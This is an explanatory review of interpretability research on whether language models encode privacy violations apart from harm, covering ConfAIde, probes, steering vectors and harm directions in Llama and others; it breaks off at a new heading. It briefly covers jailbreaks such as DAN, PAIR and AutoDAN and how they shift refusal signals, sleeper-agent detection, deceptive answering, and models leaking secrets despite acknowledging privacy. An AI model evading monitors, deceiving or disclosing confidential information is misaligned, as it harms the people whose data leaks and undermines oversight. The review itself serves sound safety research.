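# Do language models represent privacy and sensitivity separately from toxicity and harm?

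## Private, confidential, reputation-damaging and harmful: the terms and the methods

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, increasingly work with other people's personal information. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) lists patient records, payroll tables and private correspondence among the things these models now read when they run as agents, which call tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Suppose an agent at a clinic sends a patient's employer an email that thanks the manager for a quick reply, confirms the date of an appointment and mentions that the patient has depression. The email violates the patient's privacy, even though it contains no insults, threats or other toxic language.

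Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have found patterns in the models' internal numbers that separate these requests from harmless ones. Researchers began looking for a similar signal for privacy more recently. If a model has a privacy signal that is separate from its harm signal, developers could monitor it while the model runs, or adjust it so that the model discloses less. If the model has only a harm signal, a monitor built on that signal may well let the clinic's email through.

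### What the words mean

Several properties of that email could set off a detector, and only one of them is the violation itself.

A *personal identifier* is a string that points to a person, such as a name, address, phone number or email address. Engineers usually call these PII (personally identifiable information). A *sensitive topic* is a subject that people tend to keep private, such as health, sex, debt or a criminal record, whether or not the text names anyone. *Confidential information* is information that somebody has a duty to keep from others, and the duty may protect a company or a state as well as a person. *Reputation damage* is a loss of standing, which true statements can cause as well as false ones. The legal scholar Daniel Solove's taxonomy of privacy problems covers it. A *privacy violation* is a disclosure or other use of personal information that breaks the norms of its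 setting, even if the wording is polite. *Toxicity* refers to wording such as insults, slurs and threats. *Harm* is the broadest and least well defined of these terms. In ordinary speech it covers any setback to someone's interests, while in safety research it often means whatever should make a model refuse a request, such as one for bomb-making instructions.

| Case | Identifier | Sensitive topic | Confidential | Hurts reputation | Privacy violation | Toxic |
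|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's email to the employer | yes | yes | yes | perhaps | yes | no |
| The patient tells a doctor about the depression | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| A stranger online calls someone an idiot | no | no | no | hardly | no | yes |
| A banker leaks a secret merger plan | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| A newspaper recalls a politician's fraud conviction | yes | yes | no | yes | usually not | no |

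The email and the consultation share a patient, an illness and probably a name, and differ only in who the listener is. A detector that responds to health talk or to names will flag both, wrongly in the case of the consultation, which is not a privacy violation. Unless an experiment includes cases like the consultation, its results can't show whether a signal tracks violations or just medical content.

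The merger plan is secret, and leaking it may be a crime, but it reveals nothing about anyone's personal life. A model could therefore represent secrecy well without representing privacy at all. The politician's conviction is harder to classify. It is usually not considered private, because voters have an interest in it and the court record is open, but many people would call it private if it were a shop assistant's conviction from thirty years ago.

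Harm has no column because a privacy violation is usually a harm in the ordinary sense. The patient, for example, may lose a job over that email. So the question of whether models represent privacy separately from harm has to be narrowed to whether privacy violations produce an internal signal that harmful requests in general do not.

### Contextual integrity

In most of the experiments, the idea of a violation comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) tied privacy to the norms of particular settings, which govern what information is appropriate there and how it may be distributed. Nissenbaum (2019) restated the theory in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defining privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information and rejecting any definition that equates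 it with secrecy. On this view, taxpayers who report their earnings to the tax office and tenants who show landlords their finances give up no privacy, but a friend who passes on the details of someone's troubled marriage violates that person's privacy.

Five parameters describe a flow. In the clinic's email they take these values:

- the data subject, whom the information is about: the patient;
- the sender: the clinic;
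- the recipient: the employer;
- the information type, or "attribute" in Privacy in Context's *Interactive Glossary*: a diagnosis;
- the transmission principle, the condition on which the information moves: the patient gave it in confidence, for treatment.

Change the recipient to a consulting specialist and the same sentence becomes ordinary medical practice.

The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five parameters. Nissenbaum's examples include consent, notice, legal compulsion, sale and reciprocity. Reciprocity explains why people object to street cameras even though anyone in the street could already see them, an objection that puzzled the cameras' defenders. People on camera can't see who is watching them. Similarly, when court records move from a courthouse shelf to the web, the information type is the same and the label "public" still fits, but the recipients and the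 conditions of access change. The theory therefore can't be used to reach a verdict from one parameter alone, and in particular not from the fact that information is "sensitive". When a description leaves a parameter unspecified, people make different assumptions about it and reach different judgements.

A broken norm is also only a presumptive violation. Nissenbaum would then weigh the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting, such as protecting health in medicine. Patients who fear that their records will reach employers may lie to doctors or stay away, which damages their health and other people's. But protecting health can also favour disclosure against a patient's wishes, for instance to public health officials who need to trace a contagious disease.

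The drawback of this flexibility, according to several critics, is that the theory yields no determinate answers. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025) collects objections to the theory, which it describes as a dominant one, perhaps the dominant one, among privacy scholars in law and computer science. One critic, the sociologist James Rule, doubts that conscientious analysts with identical facts would agree. Diamantis worries that the better-funded party in a court case can exploit the uncertainty. In work on language models, somebody has to label each example as a violation or not before any classifier can learn the difference, and in contested cases the classifier will learn that person's judgement.

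### ConfAIde, a test of discretion

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) turns the theory into a benchmark called ConfAIde. It has four tiers, each with more context than the last.

In Tier 1, the model rates how sensitive people would find each of ten types of information on its own, such as a social security number or their health. Tier 2 adds an actor and a use, in 98 short vignettes built on a template in which a certain actor collects a certain type of information for a certain purpose. The model predicts how far people would agree that this meets their privacy expectations, on a scale from −100 to 100. A second version, Tier 2.b, expands the vignettes into short stories. "Use" is not one of the five parameters in Nissenbaum's theory, though she has come to think that the theory may need it as a sixth.

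In Tier 3, the model writes a reply instead of giving a rating. In each of 270 scenarios, one person tells a secret only to a second person, who later meets a third and has some reason to pass it on. For example, the third person might be frightened about having a rare disease, and the second might have a friend who confided that they had recovered from it. The model is told to respect privacy norms and writes what the second person should say. The reply counts as a leak if it contains the friend's name or if another language model can work out the name from it. Tier 4 consists of 20 meeting transcripts in which the early arrivals discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a surprise party or a health problem, before the colleague joins. The model must write a summary for everyone that leaves out the secret but keeps the public business, such as a deadline.

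Five crowd workers judged each item in the first three tiers. On Tier 3, a majority favoured disclosure in only 9 of the 270 scenarios. Indeterminacy is therefore a weak objection to this tier, because disclosure would be a flagrant breach of privacy in most of its scenarios.

The models of 2023 were good at rating privacy but often revealed secrets. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.86 on Tier 1, but its choices on Tier 3 correlated at only 0.10. When asked directly whether it would be acceptable to share the secret, ChatGPT gave the wrong answer in 4% of Tier 3 scenarios, yet it leaked the secret at least once in ten attempts in 93% of the scenarios. Mireshghallah and colleagues read the step-by-step reasoning behind ChatGPT's leaks and found that about half of it acknowledged the importance of privacy and then gave the secret away. These models are long out of date, but researchers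 looked at the internals of later ones because of this gap between correct judgements and wrong disclosures.

Later experiments rely mostly on Tiers 2 and 3. Tier 2 holds the information fixed while the actor and the purpose change, so a detector of sensitive topics cannot do well on it. In Tier 3 the right answer is always to withhold, so a model that had stopped talking about other people would get a perfect score. Tier 4 avoids this problem by also counting how often a model leaves out public information. On this tier, GPT-4's summaries leaked the secret 39% of the time and left out the public information 10% of the time.

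### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and runs them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes an activation, *h*, for each token, which is a list of typically a few thousand numbers. Most experiments on privacy take *h* from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. A direction is a vector in the same space as *h* along which some property of the text seems to vary.

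A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from *h*. The usual kind is logistic regression:

P(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here y = 1 might mean "this disclosure violates privacy". Training adjusts the weights *w* and the offset *b* on labelled examples but does not change the language model. The trained weights define their own direction, and w·h measures how far a text lies along it. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) fit one probe of this kind at every layer of four models. Researchers often score a probe on unseen texts by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

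A steering vector changes the model's behaviour. The common recipe, difference-in-means, takes two groups of texts, averages the activations in each and subtracts:

v = mean(h in group A) − mean(h in group B)

While the model runs, the experimenter replaces *h* with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. If the model withholds a secret in group A and reveals it in group B, adding *v* should make it more likely to withhold the secret. The two groups are the contrast set, and *v* reflects every difference between them, including any that the experimenter overlooked. Ablation instead subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *v*, to show what changes without it.

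With either method a researcher has to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no such decision. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a handful of active units out of many, in two steps:

encoder: z = ReLU(Wh + c)
decoder: ĥ = Dz

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, *c* is an offset, and *z* is several times longer than *h*. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term measures the error in reconstructing the activation, and the second penalises the total size of the entries in *z*, so that most of them end at zero. Each entry is an SAE feature, and the matching column of *D* is its direction. Researchers choose a feature's name by reading the texts that activate it most, and can ablate the feature by setting its entry to zero.

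Those names may be misleading. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a fault called feature absorption, in which a general feature does not activate because a more specific one has absorbed its direction. A feature for "personal information" could miss every phone number because phone numbers have their own feature. Anyone who switched off the general feature and saw the model still leaking phone numbers might wrongly conclude that the method had failed, or that the model has no concept of personal information.

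### Four tests of a separate representation

A privacy probe can reach high accuracy just by detecting topic if all the violations in its data mention hospitals and all the acceptable disclosures mention football. A fair test uses matched texts that keep the person and the information the same and change only what makes the disclosure acceptable. In one pair from Wang and colleagues, a doctor discusses Alex's depression with a consulting specialist to plan treatment in one text, and with friends at a dinner party in the other. Both texts involve the same person and illness, and neither is rude, so a probe that separates many such pairs isn't relying on illness, names or toxicity.

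The wording has to convey the norm somehow, but when a template produces hundreds of pairs from a few stock settings, such as a dinner party, a probe might learn the settings instead. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) treats correlated features like these as a general problem for probes. Using scenarios by other authors, such as ConfAIde's, partly addresses it. Matching also doesn't control for harm in the ordinary sense. Alex is worse off after the dinner party, so a signal for whether someone gets hurt would pass this test too.

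Testing each probe on the other category addresses that worry more directly. If privacy and harm have separate signals, a probe trained on harmful requests should fail to detect privacy violations, and vice versa. Both tests are necessary because a privacy probe that also flags bomb-making requests may only be a harm probe with wider coverage.

But a probe can also fail for reasons unrelated to what the model represents. A probe trained only on blunt, hostile prompts may misclassify a long insurance conversation because of its length and format. Barez and colleagues list "low accuracy, therefore the model does not encode the property" among the inferences that probing does not support. The choice of metric matters too. Suppose a harm probe gives every privacy violation a slightly higher score than every acceptable disclosure, but all of the scores fall below its cut-off. On a balanced set,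 its accuracy would be 50%, which is chance level, even though its AUROC would be a perfect 1. A failure would be convincing only if it showed up in the AUROC and the same probe succeeded on harmful texts in the same style as the privacy cases.

A geometric test compares the directions themselves, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A low cosine between a privacy direction and a harmfulness direction is not enough to show that the model represents two concepts. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a noisy estimate will look separate from everything. The test therefore needs a baseline, which is the similarity between two privacy directions estimated from different samples of the same kind of text. Privacy and harm differ by more than chance only if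 their directions are less similar than that.

Even then, the result may reflect the scenarios more than the concepts. In *NeuroFilter*, Das and Fioretto (2026) trained one privacy probe on conversations about insurance and another on conversations about scheduling, and found the two directions nearly at right angles in every layer of the model. If a right angle proves that two concepts are separate, then privacy in insurance and privacy in scheduling are separate concepts too. That may be true, but then the test can't establish a general concept of privacy that is separate from harm.

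All three tests measure what a classifier can extract from a model's activations, not whether the model uses that information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a model's residual stream contains a good deal of information that never shows in its next word. A probe learns its weights from labels that the experimenter supplies, and training it doesn't test whether any later layer uses the direction it finds.

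In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the features that align with a probe differ from those that affect a model's answers, though they studied truth rather than privacy. They applied an existing probe for true and false statements to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. Using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,384 features, they ranked the features by how closely their directions align with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to each feature. The top hundred features in each ranking had 12 in common. Chance would give fewer than one, so the rankings are related, but weakly. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped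 6%, though it had a large effect on the probe's own score. Removing 16 random features flipped 1%.

This result comes from one probe in one model, and the ranking by alignment ignores how strongly each feature is active. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, the features they selected flipped nearly three times as many answers as those that aligned best with the probe. So a probe can help find what drives behaviour, but its weights alone don't identify it. There seems to be a similar gap between what probes detect and how whole models behave on privacy. Wang and colleagues report near-perfect probes for privacy norms in models that still leaked secrets.

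A monitor may not need to track what drives the model's decision. It only has to raise an alarm at the right time, and it can do that using a signal that plays no part in the decision. Barez and colleagues cite work on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off. In that work, a simple difference-in-means detector picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, without anyone needing to know how the behaviour worked.

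A developer who wants to change what a model discloses needs a direction that affects disclosure, which has to be tested by intervention. If privacy and harmfulness are represented separately, steering or ablating the privacy direction should change how much the model discloses without affecting its refusals of requests for bomb-making instructions, and changing the harmfulness direction should affect refusals but not disclosures. This is the most demanding of the four tests, but it can also mislead. A vector that makes the model more cautious about everything, or reduces its output to gibberish, will lower its leakage rate, the share of cases in which it discloses what it should have withheld. The experimenter therefore has to count the proper disclosures that remain, such as the message to the consulting specialist, as well as the improper ones that stop. A side effect can also go undetected.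 If a model already refuses 99% of harmful requests, an intervention that weakens refusal may have to be large before the number of refusals visibly drops. Even a successful intervention shows only that the direction *can* change behaviour. With a large α, it may do so by pushing the activations to values that no ordinary text would produce, which reveals little about how the model decides without steering.

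## Fifty-five kinds of harm in Llama 3.1

Researchers can test whether a model represents privacy separately by training probes for many kinds of harm, including privacy harms, and comparing the probes' directions. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) did this in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They trained probes for 55 kinds of harmful request, from racial hate to employment scams, with five kinds concerning privacy. Nearly all the probes pointed in the same direction. Taken at face value, this means the model represents a request to expose someone's personal details much as it represents a request for a weapon.

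### The privacy questions

The 55 kinds of harm come from CatQA, a set of 550 questions introduced in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024). The questions are based on the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and are divided into 11 categories, each with five subcategories of ten questions. The privacy category covers data theft, surveillance, doxxing (publishing someone's personal details), deepfake creation and location tracking. Other categories also include privacy harms, such as identity theft under fraud, spyware under malware, and a question about stealing customer data under economic harm.

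The privacy questions that Bhardwaj and colleagues print are all requests for help with wrongdoing, such as publicly revealing someone's personal information without getting caught or secretly tracking a person. The clinic's email to the patient's employer contains no such request, so even a perfect data-theft probe might miss it.

For each subcategory, Shah and colleagues used the ten CatQA questions as harmful examples and ten prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, as safe ones. They recorded activations at every token and trained a probe at each of the model's 32 layers. They used the output of each layer's attention step, which moves information between tokens, because probes did slightly better there than in the residual stream.

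### One direction for almost everything

On held-out data the probes had an average accuracy of 0.90 and an average AUROC of about 0.97, with no notable differences between subcategories. Shah and colleagues then stacked the 55 weight vectors from each layer into a matrix and computed its singular value decomposition. This procedure finds the direction that captures as much as possible of the vectors' total squared length, then the best direction at right angles to the first, and so on. The squared singular value σₖ² is the amount that the k-th direction captures. The effective rank K is the smallest number of directions that together capture a chosen share τ of the total, which engineers call the energy:

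K = min { m : (σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ }

If the 55 probes were equally long and at right angles to each other, K at τ = 0.95 would be 53. Shah and colleagues found K = 1 in every layer except the second to last. The first direction's share of the energy equals the average squared cosine between the probes and that direction, weighted by the probes' squared lengths. A share of 0.95 therefore implies a typical cosine of about 0.97, compared with near zero for unrelated directions.

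CatQA's questions about nerve gas and tax loopholes share almost no vocabulary, yet their probes are nearly parallel. This looks like evidence for a single harm signal. If the model represented data theft in a distinctive way, the data-theft probe should point in a different direction from the others.

The threshold leaves some room for exceptions. If 53 of the vectors were identical and the other two were the same length but at right angles to them, the first direction would still capture 96% of the energy, and K would still be 1. Data theft and doxxing could therefore be exceptions without changing the headline result, but all five privacy probes could not.

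Removing a probe's direction also did not remove the information. For each subcategory, Shah and colleagues ablated the direction and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probes averaged 0.87 accuracy, barely below the originals, and were also nearly parallel, with an effective rank of 1 at 84% of the energy in every layer. So at least one more direction separates CatQA from Alpaca almost as well as the first. This could happen if a single concept of harm were spread over several directions, or if the two sets of texts differed in various superficial ways.

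The steering results seem more favourable to the idea that the main direction, *v*, is about harm. Shah and colleagues replaced activations *x* at five layers with

x′ = |x| · (x − αv) / |x − αv|

which moves *x* away from the harmful side and then restores its original length. On 100 harmful prompts from the JailbreakBench benchmark, the unmodified model gave safe replies 89% of the time, according to Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Steering raised this to 100% at a small cost in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Ablating *v* raised it only to 91%, a difference of two prompts. AutoDAN, an automated attack that keeps rewriting a prompt until the model complies, succeeded 94% of the time without steering and 50% with it. In Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct, where Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, AutoDAN succeeded every time with or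 without steering.

Shah and colleagues made the model safer by subtracting *v*, which is odd if *v* is a signal for "this request is harmful". Subtracting such a signal should make a model more likely to help, as the work on refusal described below suggests. Perhaps *v* has as much to do with producing harmful text as with recognising it, or perhaps steering moved the replies towards bland, Alpaca-like text that Llama Guard would not flag. The results show that *v* affects the safety of the replies, but they don't show that it is the model's concept of harm.

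### The same ten safe prompts

All 55 probes share their safe examples, and this alone could make them nearly parallel. Write μₖ for the average activation on the k-th kind of harm, μ̄ for the average over all kinds, and μ_safe for the average on the Alpaca prompts. A probe's weights are not exactly a difference in means, but the difference is a reasonable guide to what the probe learns:

μₖ − μ_safe = (μₖ − μ̄) + (μ̄ − μ_safe)

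The second bracket is the same for every kind of harm. If it is much longer than the first, the 55 directions will be almost parallel, however the model represents data theft or nerve gas. The second bracket contains every difference between CatQA questions and ten Alpaca prompts, and harmfulness is only one of them.

The phrasing of the questions is another confound. Bhardwaj and colleagues print one sample question for each of the 55 subcategories, and every one begins with "How can I". Llama processes text from left to right, so its activations at those three words are computed before anything harmful appears, but the training data still labels them as harmful. A probe that classifies them correctly must have learned something about how CatQA questions start.

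The accuracy of 0.90 can't rule this out, because the test questions have the same phrasing. Shah and colleagues also divided their data 80-10-10 into training, validation and test sets without specifying whether they divided prompts or tokens, and either would make the test weak. If they divided tokens, words from the same question ended up in both training and test sets. Each activation also carries information about the words before it, so a probe could then do well by matching test words to questions in its training set. If they divided prompts, each probe's test set came from only about two of its twenty prompts.

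Their test on new data is more informative. It used 100 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with the 55 probes merged into one detector that flags a prompt if any probe does. Average accuracy was 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5. The detector passed most of the mathematics problems as safe, although they don't look like Alpaca either. This is evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that the probes learned only to recognize text unlike Alpaca. The detector also did well on HarmBench in the middle layers. Its mistakes were mainly harmful prompts that it passed as safe in the early and late layers, and it made many more of these mistakes in Qwen. The middle layers of Llama probably contain some signal of harm that doesn't depend on CatQA's phrasing, mixed with a good deal that does.

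The data-theft probe shows little sign of having learned anything specific to data theft. Shah and colleagues ran several probes on 300 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. The highest-scoring words for data theft at layer 19 included "the", "Fairfield", "Halifax" and "spokesman", and nine of the top ten were also in the top ten for weapons at layer 16. Meanwhile, the probe for employment scams responded strongly to "confidential company databases" and "client files" in a test prompt, and "confidential" scored 0.81 in a harmless sentence about a club's secret recipe.

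The privacy probes also did not form a recognisable group. Shah and colleagues sorted the weight vectors into clusters and compared these with CatQA's 11 categories, using an index that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. The index averaged 0.0003 across layers and never exceeded 0.072. One would expect this result if the model had only a general harm signal, or if ten questions per subcategory were too few to estimate anything finer.

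Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, examined the phrasing problem in several models, including the same Llama. They trained probes to separate harmful prompts from the ordinary instructions in Alpaca and got over 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Llama probe trained on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, still flagged 79% of the innocent versions. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the probe flagged only 4%. On the original datasets, a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did about as well as the probes, without using the model's activations.

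These probes read the model's last layer. Shah and colleagues' own probes generalised poorly in the late layers, so probes of the middle layers may give better evidence. Still, a near-perfect probe whose safe examples come from Alpaca is weak evidence that the model represents harm, let alone that it represents 55 kinds of harm as a single concept.

Phrasing can just as easily make privacy seem separate when it is not. In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi (2026) took 1,000 prompts for each of seven kinds of harm, contrasted each kind with Alpaca, and tracked the resulting directions through the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints. Privacy was the kind least similar to harm in general. It moved somewhat closer once the developers began training the model to follow instructions, but it remained an outlier through the end of training.

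This is not good evidence for a distinct privacy signal, because Pace and colleagues found that privacy was already an outlier at the first checkpoint, before the model had learned anything. When they had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary, the untrained network's privacy direction still separated the prompts from Alpaca almost perfectly. An untrained network has no concept of privacy, so some feature of the texts themselves must account for this, and it may account for much of the later pattern too.

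### A worked example

Bigger samples and better phrasing would not solve the whole problem, because the choice of safe examples determines what a direction can mean. Suppose that a model's activations had only two coordinates, one for harm and one for personal topics such as medical records, and that four texts had these positions:

- a violent request: (3, 0)
- exposing a patient's record: (3, 1)
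- a doctor reading that record: (0, 1)
- a recipe: (0, 0)

A contrast is the position of one text minus the position of another.

| Contrast | Difference | Cosine with "violence minus recipe" |
|---|---|---|
| Violence minus recipe | (3, 0) | 1 |
| Exposure minus recipe | (3, 1) | 0.95 |
| Exposure minus doctor | (3, 0) | 1 |
| Doctor minus recipe | (0, 1) | 0 |

The recipe corresponds to Alpaca. The model has a separate coordinate for personal topics, but a researcher who uses the recipe as the safe example for both kinds of harm may conclude that the model barely distinguishes privacy from violence. The two resulting directions, (3, 0) and (3, 1), have a cosine of 9 / (3 × √10), or 0.95. Their first singular direction captures 97% of the energy, so the effective rank K is 1 at the threshold that Shah and colleagues used.

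A second researcher compares the doctor with the recipe and finds a direction for private information at right angles to harm. That finding is correct, but a monitor built on it would flag the doctor and the exposure equally, because only harm distinguishes exposing the record from reading it for treatment in this model. A model can therefore represent privacy as a separate topic while representing privacy violations only as harm.

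A third coordinate can represent a signal for privacy violations, with a value of 2 for the exposure and 0 for the other texts. Exposure minus recipe then becomes (3, 1, 2), and its cosine with violence minus recipe falls to 0.80. A model with no violation signal but a stronger response to personal topics would give the same cosine if it put the exposure at (3, 2.25, 0) and the doctor at (0, 2.25, 0). Only exposure minus doctor distinguishes the two models. Its cosine with violence minus recipe is 0.83 in the model with a violation signal and 1 in the model without one.

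Shared phrasing works in the same way. Suppose the violent request and the doctor's request both begin with "How can I", the recipe doesn't, and the shared phrasing adds 5 to another coordinate for both requests. Adding this coordinate to the original two-coordinate model raises the cosine between the violence-recipe and doctor-recipe contrasts from 0 to 0.84.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, used contrasts closer to exposure minus doctor. They kept CatQA's 11 categories but matched each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic. In one privacy pair, the harmful prompt asks for help secretly copying a coworker's private files from a shared computer, and the harmless one asks for help backing up the user's own files. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) had created similar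 pairs by asking GPT-4 for minimal edits to the CatQA questions.

Park and colleagues computed a direction for each category in each of three models, using 100 such pairs per category. They also computed a general harm direction from pairs drawn from all the categories, and subtracted from each category's direction the part that lay along it. They then added the remainder to the activations of harmless prompts while asking the model whether the prompt could cause harm. The privacy remainder made the models somewhat more likely to answer yes. The remainders for hate and adult content had much larger effects, and those for several other categories had almost none. Privacy violation, at least as CatQA defines it, seems to have a modest harm signal separate from the general one.

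That signal may not stay separate from general harm in later layers. When Park and colleagues added a leftover direction at one layer, the activations in later layers usually became more similar to the general harm direction, and more so than when they added random directions. A privacy direction at right angles to harm in one layer can therefore still contribute to the general harm signal in later ones.

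### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models refuse many harmful questions and answer almost all Alpaca prompts, so a "harm" probe could also pick up the model's preparation to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by using cases where models mistakenly answer harmful instructions or refuse harmless ones.

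Zhao and colleagues compared activations at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the chat formatting. At the first position, harmful instructions that the model answered resembled other harmful instructions. At the second, they resembled harmless instructions that the model answered. Harmless instructions that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction from the first position and the refusal direction from the second had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

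Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore put the instruction inside a question. For example, they told the model that a user wants to make a cake and asked it to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

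The second result is ambiguous, because "No" is both the right answer about a cake and a typical way to begin a refusal. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the user wants to make a bomb, and adding the refusal direction made the model answer "No" there too. They accepted in a discussion of the work that their refusal direction may be shallow and directly elicit words of refusal. Even so, the two directions have opposite effects on the same question, which is hard to explain if they are one signal.

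*HARC* (2026) later found that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, can change the harmfulness and refusal signals independently. A jailbreak called DAN suppressed the refusal signal in the prompt but not the harmfulness signal. Another, PAIR, suppressed the harmfulness signal and activated the refusal signal.

For privacy, the more important finding is that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. A model may refuse requests about doxxing and bombs in identical words and still represent them differently. Someone who takes a "harm" direction from the end of the prompt may be comparing privacy with refusal, and could overstate or understate the overlap between privacy and harm depending on which privacy requests the model refuses.

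### Probes for privacy and toxicity during training

By early 2024, Qian, Zhang and colleagues had trained separate probes for privacy and toxicity in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024). They used 360 checkpoints from the training of one 7-billion-parameter model in the LLM360 project. They trained probes for five properties of a statement: whether it is true, whether it is toxic, whether it contains a stereotype, whether its capital letters are scrambled, and whether it respects privacy. For privacy they used the vignettes in Tier 2 of ConfAIde.

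The probes were most accurate in the middle layers. Their accuracy rose early in training and then levelled off, which suggests that they relied on more than wording, since wording would have been available from the start. The topic problem is also less of a concern for the privacy result than for results from CatQA. But Tier 2 is small. Qian, Zhang and colleagues held out a fifth of the data, which can't have been more than about forty examples.

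Five accurate probes don't show that the model has five separate concepts, because each probe was tested only on its own kind of data. Qian, Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing for overlap with their steering experiments. They built a truthfulness vector from a checkpoint halfway through training and added it to the finished chat model, AmberChat. Toxic outputs fell from 9.2% to 3.6%, and accuracy on ConfAIde rose from 51% to 62%. This could mean that truthfulness, toxicity and privacy share part of their representation. However, a truthfulness vector from AmberChat itself reduced toxicity by about as much but changed the ConfAIde score by only one point, and a fairness vector reduced toxicity but left the ConfAIde score unchanged. AmberChat's starting score was also at chance level for a choice between two answers, so the one large gain may reflect a change in how it picks answers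 rather than better judgement about privacy.

### Weights shared by privacy and fairness

Some of the same researchers later found a connection between privacy and fairness in a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024) noticed in *The Tug of War Within* that training a model to handle privacy questions better tended to make it worse on fairness. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of privacy questions that Qwen2-7B-Instruct handled appropriately from 74% to 79%, but lowered the share for fairness from 67% to 54%.

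They suspected that the two abilities depend on some of the same "neurons", by which they mean individual weights. To find these, they estimated how much the model's error on a set of example answers would change if they set a given weight *W* to zero:

I(W) = average of |W × ∂L/∂W|

L is the error, which is large when the model assigns the example answer a low probability. They computed this score once with privacy examples and once with fairness examples, then selected the weights that ranked near the top both times. They set these weights to zero, except for those that matter for general abilities. Privacy and fairness scores improved in all four models they tried. Qwen2 went from 74% to 84% on privacy and from 67% to 75% on fairness without any training, while Mistral-7B gained about five points on privacy and one on fairness. Statistical dependence between the models' activations on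 privacy questions and on fairness questions also fell.

Qian, Liu and colleagues interpret this as separating two concepts that had shared the same weights. That would make the result strange, because deleting weights that held part of the model's knowledge of privacy and fairness should have made it worse at both.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, suggest another explanation. They used a similar score but kept its sign, which let them find the weights that help a model produce harmful answers. They set those weights to zero, again sparing the ones that ordinary tasks need. Removing at most about one weight in 100,000 greatly reduced the harmful answers that jailbreaks could extract. Removing weights identified from one kind of harm also reduced other kinds. Privacy violation was one of the five kinds, and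 they kept the kinds separate. For instance, when they tested weights from malware on privacy, they left out prompts about malware that steals personal data. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, but they became more cautious and refused some harmless requests, including ordinary questions about finance.

The weights that privacy and fairness share may be of this sort, helping a model comply with sensitive requests of any kind. Deleting them would raise both scores by making the model more cautious, since the right response to a request for someone's social security number is to refuse. The overlap would then be in how models answer bad requests. Orgad and colleagues found that producing harmful answers is separable from recognising harm, so the shared weights are weak evidence of whether a model *recognises* a privacy violation as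 something distinct.

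## A harmfulness probe tested on privacy violations

CatQA's privacy questions are open requests for help with wrongdoing. But when an insurer's representative asks a hospital about a patient's family history, the request sounds routine and is improper only because of who is asking. Das and Fioretto built NeuroFilter to catch requests like this from a model's activations. They found that an ordinary harm probe mostly failed to catch them. Its accuracy never exceeded 65%, compared with 50% for guessing and close to 100% for probes trained on the privacy requests themselves.

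Das and Fioretto conclude that models have no universal concept of harmfulness, and that privacy violations have their own directions, which differ between settings. Their results are good evidence that a harm probe makes a poor privacy monitor, but weaker evidence for the claim about concepts, because harm probes also tend to fail this kind of test when the subject is harm.

### Who may learn what

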